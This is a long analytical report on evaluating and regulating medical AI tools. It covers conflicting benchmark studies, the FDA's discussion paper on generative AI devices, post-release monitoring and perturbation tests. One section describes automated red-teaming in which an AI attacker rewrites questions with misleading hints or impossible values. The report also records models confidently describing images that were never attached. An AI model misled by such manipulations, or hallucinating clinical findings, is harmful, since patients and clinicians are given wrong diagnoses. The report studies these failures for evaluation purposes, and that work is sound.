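The 100 clinicians' questions were not in the first version of the paper, which relied on MedQA and HealthBench alone. An anonymous reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, its GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its GPT-5 was among the best performers. Even if no test questions had leaked, a model trained to standards similar to the grader's might score well partly because the two shared a style. The reviewer also noted that both benchmarks were public, so the general-purpose models might have been trained on them.

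The NYU team responded by adding the physicians' ratings, which don't depend on OpenAI's rubrics or on an AI grader, and by using questions that had never been public. For HealthBench, they replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This made it harder for one company's preferences to decide the result, but the three graders were also the general-purpose models under test. The reviewer said some circularity remained and wanted the human ratings to be the main evidence. The team agreed and called HealthBench supplementary.

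The results on the two public benchmarks had another weakness, because the general-purpose models had several extra months of development. The team tested the clinical tools on these benchmarks between September and November 2025, but tested the general-purpose models in February 2026, after replacing GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with newer versions. It tested all the products on the clinicians' questions in February, which is one more reason to trust those results most.

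### OpenEvidence's objections

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology, accusing the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and institution required. Outsiders can't easily check the accusation. A hidden motive could have influenced the choice of questions and rating criteria, though the physicians still would not have known which answers came from OpenEvidence.

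The company also argued that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and answers. This is a serious objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but prior exposure does not explain the ratings on the private questions. The objection is also awkward for OpenEvidence because, as Kucharski points out, the company had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, which MedQA's questions are based on.

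A third objection was that HealthBench rewards style. OpenEvidence gave an example in which its answer scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Presentation also affected the physicians' ratings, and they gave OpenEvidence its lowest rating, 2.84, for clarity. If the overall figure is a simple average of the four criteria, leaving out clarity would raise it from 3.24 to about 3.37. But clarity has some clinical value, since a busy doctor may misread a disorganised answer.

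UpToDate's maker complained that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the results, because the team had released only some of the 100 questions. Keeping the rest private prevents contamination but also stops the companies from checking them.

### A second study with the opposite result

Within weeks, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenEvidence was better than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each of 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, physicians in the relevant specialty saw two answers without knowing their source and chose the better one or called it a tie. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded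 its share of wins by 21.1 points. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, sources and ease of checking.

None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It contacted 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half of those had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not. Every product also did better on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

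Each kind of product won on questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a product of that kind. This may partly explain the conflicting results, since Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. But it can't fully explain them, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. On those questions, the NYU team's AI graders put GPT-5.2 about 25 points ahead of OpenEvidence, whereas the physicians in the second study preferred OpenEvidence's answers on 187 such questions. The studies also used different product versions and grading methods. When Feng and colleagues asked a panel of AI models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, without a rubric, the panel's ranking of the four products had almost no relation to the physicians' ranking.

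Both studies have strengths, but anyone who dislikes either result can find a respectable reason to reject it. OpenEvidence can cite contamination and style, and its competitors can cite who ran the survey and where the questions came from. OpenAI staff objected to the format of a test in which ChatGPT Health had done badly. Saturation makes such disputes harder to settle. A company could less easily dismiss a bad score on a trusted benchmark that still separated the leading products. Buyers instead have MedQA, where the scores are too close together to separate those products and may be contaminated, and newer tests whose results depend on who chose the questions and how they graded the answers.

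The dispute weakens any claim about which model is best more than it weakens the claim that the models are competent. In the NYU study, every product averaged above 3 out of 4. But neither study had doctors answer the questions themselves, so neither shows whether the products' answers are better than a doctor's.

A hospital could avoid some of the argument by using questions from its own clinicians, fixing the grading rules before seeing any answers, and testing all the products in the same week. The physicians in the second study took about two minutes per comparison, so 1,800 ratings would take about 60 hours of physicians' time. Feng and colleagues collected all of their ratings in six days.

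## The view that review should continue after release

A fourth group wants regulators to replace one-off approval with checks that continue for as long as a product is in use, because even a comparison finished in six days describes products that may change the following week. People who hold this view can still find benchmarks and trials useful, as long as they accept that a result from before release describes one version of a product, with one group of users, at one time.

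### The case for repeated checks

Supporters often compare AI products with doctors. A medical graduate passes exams, works under supervision and then faces periodic re-evaluation. Nobody tests new doctors on every situation they might meet, because there are far too many. Testers can't cover every situation for a chatbot either, because it accepts any question in any wording.

Real use also supplies far more cases than any test. A product that handles 100,000 conversations a month produces, in nine days, the 30,000 cases needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, although somebody still has to find out which answers were wrong.

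The conditions of use can change too, as they did when COVID-19 filled the University of Michigan's wards and nurses complained about the number of sepsis alerts. According to Law (2025), in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers its own evaluation methods useful as a baseline but not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing conditions. Under these methods, companies test most AI devices on past cases or fixed benchmarks.

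Monitoring can also make an early release less of a gamble. Recall the hospital that doesn't know whether a tool will prevent five errors a year or cause three. If p is the probability that the tool helps, the hospital can expect to prevent 20p errors over five years with a one-year trial first, and 40p − 15 if it starts immediately and never checks, so an immediate start is better only if p is above 75%. Now suppose that it starts immediately, monitors the results, and stops after a year if the tool is doing harm:

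Start now and monitor: (8p − 3) + 4 × 5p = 28p − 3

This is better than a trial if p is above 37.5%, half the previous threshold. But the formula assumes that monitoring always reveals the harm. If it works only half the time, the total falls to 34p − 9 and the threshold rises to 64%. The case for early release therefore depends heavily on how well monitoring works.

### Predetermined change control plans

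A company that makes a significant change to an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This requirement poorly suits software that its maker could improve every few months. A predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises together with the device, lists future changes that the maker may introduce without a new application. The agency accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's current recommendations are in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalised in August 2025.

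*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts of a plan. The first lists the changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable, and must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a protocol for making each change, covering the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and how the company will release or reverse the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

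Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company checks before each update whether the change is on the list and whether it has followed the protocol exactly, including the pass marks. If both are true, it records the change in its quality system, tells users what is different and releases the update. If not, it usually needs a new application. A company that departs from its plan may be selling what US law calls an adulterated or misbranded device.

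The December 2024 guidance includes an example, kept in the 2025 version, of intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen levels, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still catches nearly as many real emergencies. To use invented numbers, suppose the original version catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a margin of two percentage points. The company must then show that the new version raises significantly fewer false alarms and, after allowing for statistical error, catches at least 88% of emergencies. If it succeeds, it can release the update without asking the FDA.

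Now suppose the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable. The product may well be better, but the company has to apply again before adding this claim, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Similarly, a plan might let the maker of a skin-lesion tool for clinicians support more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not offer the tool directly to patients.

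The guidance also asks how companies will keep test data away from the people developing the model, and how they will prevent bias if they reuse that data. Reuse can bias results because a company could try 20 retrained versions on the same test and release the highest scorer, whose lead might be partly luck.

These plans work best when the device maker controls the model. A company whose product runs on GPT or Gemini doesn't decide what changes in the next version and may not know what those changes are. It could perhaps write a plan to switch to the next model if the whole product still passes its tests. But a new foundation model can change every answer the product gives, so the switch is hard to describe as a specific and limited modification.

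### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked for advice on this problem and many others in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. The paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away, since the main guidance on AI devices came years after the agency's 2019 discussion paper.

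The paper first sorts a device's functions by risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, which ranges from only providing information, such as a risk score, to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, although both are only advice. When software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower-risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

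Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its position on the risk scale. The same output may also count as riskier when it goes to a patient, who is less able than a clinician to notice a mistake. The FDA recognises that too much caution can cause harm, as can too little, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department is also unsafe.

The amount of evidence would depend on the risk. Before release, a device would go through a two-stage process that the FDA calls a competency-based assessment and models loosely on the training of doctors. The first stage is benchmarking, which covers ten elements in four groups, according to Innolitics.

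| Group | Elements | Examples of what a test would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 | Slow escalation of an emergency, false confidence, needless refusals |
| Clinical proficiency | 4 | Settling on a diagnosis too early, wrong doses for a patient's weight |
| Generalisability | 2 | Different answers to a reworded question, worse results for some groups of patients |
| Agentic tasks, where relevant | 1 | Irreversible steps without a human check |

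The benchmarks would apply to the finished product, including its instructions, search tools and safeguards, because a foundation model's score is unlikely to establish that a product built on it is competent. Innolitics also reports that the FDA lists contamination, saturation and unrepresentative questions as problems with public benchmarks. The agency therefore doesn't assume that existing tests such as MedQA would be adequate.

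The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks how the product performs in realistic conditions. The paper describes five methods: testing it on past patients' data, running it silently during real care, having actors play patients, asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases, and running a prospective study. The FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study, while some people would require one before any deployment. The agency's questions still address some of their concerns. According to the law firm WSGR, it asks whether a study should sometimes measure the clinician and the AI together, and whether it should compare the product with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

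The FDA is considering three ways to monitor products after release. A company could rerun the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, and compare the results with thresholds set in advance. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Software could detect drift, changes over time in the patients, the data or the product's performance. The most consequential question in the paper is whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before release in return for this monitoring.

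Innolitics strongly favours the trade and had proposed it at an FDA meeting in 2024. It argues that studies before release can bankrupt a company before it has any revenue, while a good manufacturer would monitor its product anyway. The consultancy's clients would benefit from lighter requirements, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Its confident claim that the trade would give the FDA more evidence overall is weaker, because even a large amount of data on how a product is used may reveal little about whether patients are better off with it.

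### When the foundation model changes

A medical device built on a foundation model can change without its maker doing anything, when the model's developer updates the model. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates and which changes need its approval. The options it lists range from a note in the company's own records to authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

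Contracts can solve part of the problem. A device maker can pay for access to a fixed version of a model and require notice before the developer withdraws it. That gives the company time to test the replacement, but developers don't keep old versions available forever. Innolitics also suggested rerunning a set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

The FDA also suggests voluntary "master files". A foundation model's developer would give the agency a confidential file containing, for example, details of the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare, along with a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. According to Innolitics, a file would not authorise the model for any use, and device makers would still have to provide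 evidence for their own products.

It is unclear why a developer would take part. The developer does the work and bears the risk of disclosure, while most of the benefit goes to its customers, and the FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could strengthen that incentive by preferring models that have a file, but only if several comparable models compete for their business.

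### Responses to the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, with more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One dispute is about who should be accountable for the devices' safety and performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be accountable because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. This argument is convincing for faults in the model, but a developer can't see whether a hospital's staff have stopped checking the output, so hospitals would still have to do some of the monitoring.

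Business groups worry more about unclear rules. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Otherwise, it argues, companies might classify similar products differently or design products around the category boundaries instead of the actual risks. The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It would replace the language of "competency" with tests of particular tasks, because a device that passes a set of tests may not be able to handle the many untested situations that a competent doctor can.

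That objection challenges the basis of the comparison with doctors. Examiners can infer a lot from a human candidate's answers because they know roughly how abilities go together in people. A graduate who can explain the treatment of a rare disease will almost certainly notice that a patient's message describes a stroke. Nobody has shown that this inference is reliable for language models, whose abilities are less even.

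Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, raises a more basic problem in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). A pass mark should follow from what the designers intended the product to do, but the paper doesn't explain how to specify this for a product whose outputs vary and whose model keeps changing. She also thinks the ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers. Earlier FDA guidance allowed companies to settle some questions after release, but she has found the agency reluctant to accept this in practice.

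The disagreement over the FDA's powers predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the agency's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways for the new technologies.

Both sides have very little experience with regulated generative AI. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which has a narrow language-model function supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive, however, counts no regulated use of generative AI in devices on the market. Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. A general-purpose chatbot that someone consults at home may therefore remain outside all of these checks.

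### British and European rules

In 2023, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, agreed with the FDA and Health Canada on principles for predetermined change control plans. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale have applied in Great Britain since June 16, 2025. The MHRA and FDA are still developing rules for generative AI, and their officials compared efforts at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

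The European Union has put a similar idea into binding law. Under its AI Act, a high-risk system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month. Separate EU rules already require monitoring of medical devices after sale.

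### Running a saturated benchmark again

Rerunning a benchmark is the cheapest of the three kinds of monitoring and the easiest to automate. But if the benchmark was already saturated when the product came out, rerunning it will reveal only large declines in performance.

Suppose a product scored 97% on a 1,273-question test with a pass mark of 90%. After an update, the product could get 89 more questions wrong and still pass. The company could raise the pass mark to 97%, but then an update exactly as good as the original would fail about half the time by chance.

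Item response theory shows why easy questions are poor at detecting a decline in a model's ability. Suppose an update lowers a model's ability by a full unit, which is a very large loss. On a question with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty four units below the model's original ability, its chance of success falls only from 98% to 95%. On a question with the same discrimination but a difficulty equal to its original ability, the chance falls from 50% to 27%. The score would therefore fall by three points on a saturated test made up of questions like the first, and by 23 points on a harder test made up of questions like the second.

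Rare dangers are even harder to detect. If an update raises the rate of dangerous answers from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the model would give between two and three more of them on average in a test of 1,273 questions, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide the difference. In a product with 100,000 conversations a month, the same change would add 200 dangerous answers a month.

The score could even rise while the product gets worse, if the benchmark is public and the new foundation model saw its questions in training. WSGR reports that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep sealed test sets, which would reduce this risk. But sealing doesn't make easy questions harder, and a fixed test can't detect changes it doesn't cover, such as the new image format that made the kidney model fail in Toronto.

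Companies can learn more from a saturated test by comparing two versions' answers instead of their total scores. If both versions score 97% but disagree on 30 questions, a clinician can read those 30 and judge whether the new mistakes are more dangerous than the old ones. Harder benchmarks would help more because they leave room to measure both improvement and decline. On the real-world cases in Med Evidence Bench, for example, the best system scored 0.447. A regulator that relies on repeated benchmarking would therefore have to keep replacing the tests, and the thresholds from the original approval would not automatically apply to the new ones.

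### Watching real outputs

Real conversations include odd wording and unexpected combinations of symptoms that test writers leave out, and they change as the patients change. Clinicians who read these conversations can find failures that nobody thought to test for, though how many they find depends on which conversations they read.

Suppose that 100 of the conversations in the product with 100,000 conversations a month contain a dangerous answer. If clinicians review 500 conversations at random, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. At ten minutes each, the review takes about 83 hours. If a program first flags 2,000 suspicious conversations, including 80 of the dangerous ones, a random 500 of the flagged conversations would contain about 20 dangerous answers and take the same time to review.

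The program would miss the other 20, which are scattered among the 98,000 conversations it marked harmless. Reviewers would have to read about 14,700 of those for a 95% chance of finding one. Discovering the program's blind spot would therefore take a lot of reviewers' time, and a program that runs on a similar language model may well share the product's blind spots. The FDA asks whether such "supervisory agents" could do part of the monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate them.

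Reading a conversation also has limits that no sampling method removes. If a patient never mentioned the chest pain, the reviewer won't know about it, and a reasonable reply to an incomplete story will look fine. The transcript doesn't show whether the patient followed the advice or ended up in hospital a week later. Finding out requires a link to medical records, which a hospital may have but the maker of a consumer app usually doesn't.

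Reports of harm can fill some of this gap, but only if someone suspects the software was involved. In response to an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association asked the agency to update its reporting system to capture AI-specific problems, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7.

Even good outcome data can mislead, because a useful product changes the outcomes. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the records may show a correct warning as a false alarm. Other changes at the hospital can also hide or mimic the product's effect, as in any before-and-after comparison. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching sudden breakdowns than at showing whether a product does more good than harm. To learn that, a hospital needs a comparison group, which it could create by leaving the tool off in some randomly chosen clinics.

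Drift monitoring catches some sudden breakdowns even when the right answers aren't known. When the Toronto model labelled every kidney as blocked, software that tracked the share of positive results could have raised an alarm within days, long before surgeons had decided which infants needed an operation. It would not have detected a model that kept the usual share of positive results but assigned them to the wrong infants. Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a hospital tracks 20 independent measures every week and investigates each one that crosses the usual 5% significance level, it can expect an average of one false alarm a week even if nothing has changed.

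Delayed review also exposes more users to dangerous answers. If the update that adds 200 dangerous answers a month goes to all users and the company reviews its data quarterly, about 600 people will receive such an answer before the first review. If it goes to 5% of users first, about 30 will. A small first release produces fewer cases to learn from, though, so the company would have to review a larger share of them.

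Finally, somebody has to act on the results. Many organisations did not, and kept using Epic's original sepsis model. If the FDA accepted more uncertainty before release, it would need to state in advance which results oblige a company to reverse an update or withdraw a product, and it would need the power to enforce those rules. The predetermined change control plan is a model for setting such rules, since it can include criteria for returning to an earlier version. If Lenz is right about the law, it may be up to Congress to grant the power to enforce them.

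## Whether a near-perfect score survives changes to the question

A score of 96% on MedQA could mean that a model has mastered the medicine or that it is very good at exam questions. The four views differ on this point because a hospital can rely on medical knowledge in a way that it can't rely on exam skill. Researchers can test which explanation is right by changing the questions and seeing how the model's answers change.

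In the invented question about the woman with Graves' disease, the right answer was antibodies that stimulate the thyroid. A model that understands the case should still choose antibodies if someone reorders the options or adds that her brother recently had a thyroid infection. If someone replaces the antibody option with "none of the above", the model should switch to the new option. If someone deletes her symptoms and leaves only the four options, the model should have to guess, which would earn about 25% over many such questions. A model that scores much higher must be using something else, such as its memory of the question or a pattern in how examiners write wrong answers.

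Perturbation tests, which change a benchmark's questions to see whether a model's score holds, are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret. The total score can stay the same even when the model's answers change, since ten new mistakes and ten new correct answers cancel out. A lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. The obvious way to check is to give doctors both versions, but few studies do this.

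### Questions about images that the model never saw

A Microsoft-led team tested six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered versions of six medical benchmarks that involve images. When the team removed the images, GPT-5's score on questions from the medical journal JAMA fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), it fell from 80.9% to 67.6%.

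The drop on JAMA is small mostly because the text alone is usually enough to answer the questions, as clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the team found. The team therefore also selected NEJM questions that require the image. A model that can't see the image should score about 20% on these, since each has five options.

| Version of the question | GPT-5, no image | GPT-5, with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with image |
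|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% | 37.1% | 67.4% |
| Options reordered | 32.0% | 70.9% | 33.1% | 70.3% |
| Four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% | 17.1% | 92.6% |

Without the image, both models scored almost twice as high as they would have by guessing. That advantage disappeared when the team replaced all the wrong options, so it must have come largely from the original options, which the models may have seen in training or found easy to narrow down. But the columns with images show that the models did use the images when they had them. Reordering the options didn't lower their scores, and the new wrong options were apparently easy to rule out for a model that could see the picture.

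GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually declined to answer. Declining is the right behaviour for a clinical tool, although it would look like the worst result on a leaderboard.

In another test, the team swapped the image for one that supported a different option. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Both models therefore gave the answer the new image supported about half the time, whereas a model that had simply memorised the old answers would have scored close to zero. Some of their errors may be defensible, because the unchanged text could still favour the old diagnosis.

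The team also read the models' explanations and found correct answers that were justified by features the image did not contain. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) measured a similar problem in the Spanish residency exam by examining how four small open models justified their answers to 108 questions. In between 13% and 38% of their correct answers, the models rejected a wrong option for a wrong reason, and they were no less confident about these answers. However, a written explanation may not reflect how a model chose its answer. Asking the models for a reason for every option also changed their answers, and made one model 15 points less accurate.

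Newer models still score well without images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. This ratio overstates how well the models do without images, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 50% with images and 37.5% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would score 25% on four-option questions.

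In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a score above the radiologists' on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The experiment doesn't prove that the leading models use the same clues, since the small model was trained specifically on this benchmark.

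In the same experiment, when a question mentioned an image but none was attached, the models described the missing image in confident detail more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from these imaginary images often included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photo failed to upload might get such a diagnosis with no sign that the photo was missing.

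*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) included a still newer model, GPT-5.5, in a test of 4,751 questions from ten domains, not all of them medical. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. That figure is a poor guide to any single model's accuracy, because five models guessing at random would get at least one correct answer on 76% of four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁵), though some of the test's questions were not multiple choice.

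### The restructured Polish exams

Text-only exams are closer to MedQA. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) collected 38,431 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some of them in English translation. They changed the format of 68% of the questions and gave both versions to 21 models.

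Many of the original questions list several statements and offer combinations of them as answers, such as "1, 3 and 5 are true". In the new version, the model has to list the true statements itself, and it gets credit only if the whole list is correct. In a second group of questions, the team removed options such as "answers C and D are correct" and asked for every correct answer. In a third group, they replaced the correct answer with "none of the answers is correct".

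The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones. These are its results on the Polish final exam for medical graduates:

| Change | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| List the true statements | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Mark every correct answer | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| Correct answer replaced with "none" | 88.3% | 52.8% |

The first two changes make the questions harder. With five statements there are 31 possible lists, so the chance of a lucky guess falls from 20% to about 3%. The ready-made combinations also help anyone with partial knowledge. A candidate who is sure that statement 1 is true and statement 4 is false may be able to rule out all but one combination. If each question had five statements and the model's errors were independent, a score of 62.8% would mean it judged about 91% of the statements correctly (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.63). Doctors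 would presumably do worse on the new format too, but without their scores nobody can tell how much of the 21-point drop is specific to the model.

Lucky guessing can't explain the drop of more than 35 points in the third row, because the number of options stayed the same. The drop is better evidence that the model often picks the most plausible option without checking whether it is right. That matters in a clinic, where the correct diagnosis may be one that nobody has considered. Still, ruling out four plausible options takes more knowledge than recognising a familiar one. A model could also reasonably read a question about the most likely diagnosis as asking for the best of the listed options.

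A model can also pass this test because it favors the answer "none". MediPhi, a small medical model, improved from 33.5% to 61.0% on the same exam when "none" became the correct answer, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a bias towards that option. A fair test would include questions where "none" is available but wrong, so that a model couldn't gain by always choosing it.

For one group of questions, the team removed the answer options. Qwen3.5-122B got an average of 63.1% of these right, as graded by another language model. The grader was somewhat lenient. In a sample of 743 replies from other models, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220.

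The team found little sign of contamination that would explain the drops. They estimated how familiar six of the models were with exam questions from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If the models had memorised old exams, the 2026 questions should have been much less familiar, but they weren't. The check did not include Qwen3.5-122B, but it did include a smaller model from the same family. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used questions with restricted access and also found no evidence of substantial direct contamination. So a model can depend heavily on an exam's format without having memorised its questions, and keeping the questions secret would not solve that problem.

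The study provides less evidence about saturated scores, because Qwen3.5-122B averaged only 77% on the original versions of the changed questions and the team did not test the flagship commercial models. The results also suggest that trivial changes disrupt weaker models more easily. An earlier version of the benchmark included a sample answer in its instructions. When the team removed it and restricted the models to valid answers, Meditron3-70B's score rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while Qwen3.5-122B's hardly changed. Much of Meditron's gain may be due to the required answer format, which also caused Command R+'s score of 2.65% on MedQA.

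These problems are less likely to affect the comparisons between o1 and doctors in the emergency room, because o1 had no answer options to choose from.

### An adversary that keeps trying

Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* used automated red-teaming to alter medical benchmark questions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) later applied automated red-teaming to 15 models in four areas of safety, and to a sixteenth model in only one of those areas.

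| Area | Test material | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | MedQA questions that the model had answered correctly | 94% (median) |
| Privacy | 81 requests that would breach privacy law | 86% |
| Bias | 415 cases, with an added sentence that invites a biased judgement | 81% |
| Hallucination | 131 prompts on which older GPT models had always failed | about 74% |

The team began the robustness test by telling the models that more than one option could be correct. This mild change lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%, but 14 of the 16 models still passed the 60% threshold that the team used for the US licensing exam.

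For each model, the team then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and had an AI attacker alter them. The attacker had six tools: it could replace the correct answer with "none", add more wrong options, reverse the question so that it asked which treatments are *not* the best, insert irrelevant details, add a misleading hint, or change a measurement to an impossible value. After each reply it chose a new tool or combination, stopping when the model made a mistake or after five rounds. The most robust model, o4-mini, eventually failed on 69% of its questions.

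This procedure measures whether the attacker can find a change that works, not how often the model fails. If each attempt had a 43% chance of producing a wrong answer and the attempts were independent, five attempts would overturn 94% of the answers (1 − 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.94). For o4-mini, a 21% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 69%. The real attempts were not independent, since the attacker learned from earlier failures, but the calculation shows that repeated attempts can overturn most answers even when each attempt is more likely to fail than succeed.

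Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use also requires knowing how often such changes occur there. If 5% of real conversations contained a misleading hint and the model followed the hint in half of them, hints would cause wrong answers in 2.5% of conversations. That is far below 94%, but in a product with 100,000 conversations a month it would still mean 2,500 wrong answers a month.

Some of the tools for changing questions also make them harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), a preprint by Pan, Jian and colleagues, acknowledges this for reversed questions, where the model must find every wrong option and gets no credit for a partial list. Reversal was the most effective tool, with an average success rate of 60%. Two physicians checked samples of the changed questions and judged 96% of the reversed ones valid, but only 86% of those with extra options. The attacker stops as soon as the model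 appears to make an error, so faulty questions are probably more common among its successes than in these samples.

Pan and colleagues reply that unrealistic puzzles still show whether a model understands the medicine, and they infer from the failures that high scores may reflect superficial memorisation. The first point is somewhat persuasive, since a doctor who knows the right treatment should usually recognise the wrong ones. The inference about memorisation doesn't follow, because a model may know the treatment and still mishandle an awkward instruction, and the Polish exams show that scores can fall steeply without much sign of memorisation.

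Other tools imitate things that happen in clinics, such as a nurse entering a temperature of 48°C by mistake or a patient insisting on a diagnosis found online. The team used three such tools on 192 HealthBench conversations, with the six models that had done best on them. The attacker had only one attempt per conversation. It picked a criterion that the model's original reply had met and tried to make the next reply violate it. This worked 76% of the time on average.

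This is stronger evidence than the 94% figure because it doesn't depend on repeated attempts, exam options or reversed questions. It still doesn't measure how often models would violate the criterion in ordinary use, since the attacker knew which criterion to target. A model's replies also vary between runs, so some would have violated the criterion even if nobody had changed the conversation.

The 86% failure rate for privacy came from direct requests rather than attacks, such as a request for a sick note that would reveal the patient's diagnosis. The rate is therefore a fair estimate of how these models handled requests of that kind, and an explicit reminder of the privacy rules reduced it only to 67%. The hallucination figure is a poor guide to performance on typical questions, because the team chose prompts that older models had already failed.

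### Fixed changes and newer models

Models fail much less often on tests that change every question once, in the same way, than they did against the attacker. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) rewrote cases to put GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max under different kinds of narrative pressure. When the models had to judge which problem was most urgent, each changed about 5% of its answers. But on a test of whether they noticed contradictions, GPT-5 reversed nine correct judgements in 40 cases, far more than the other models did.

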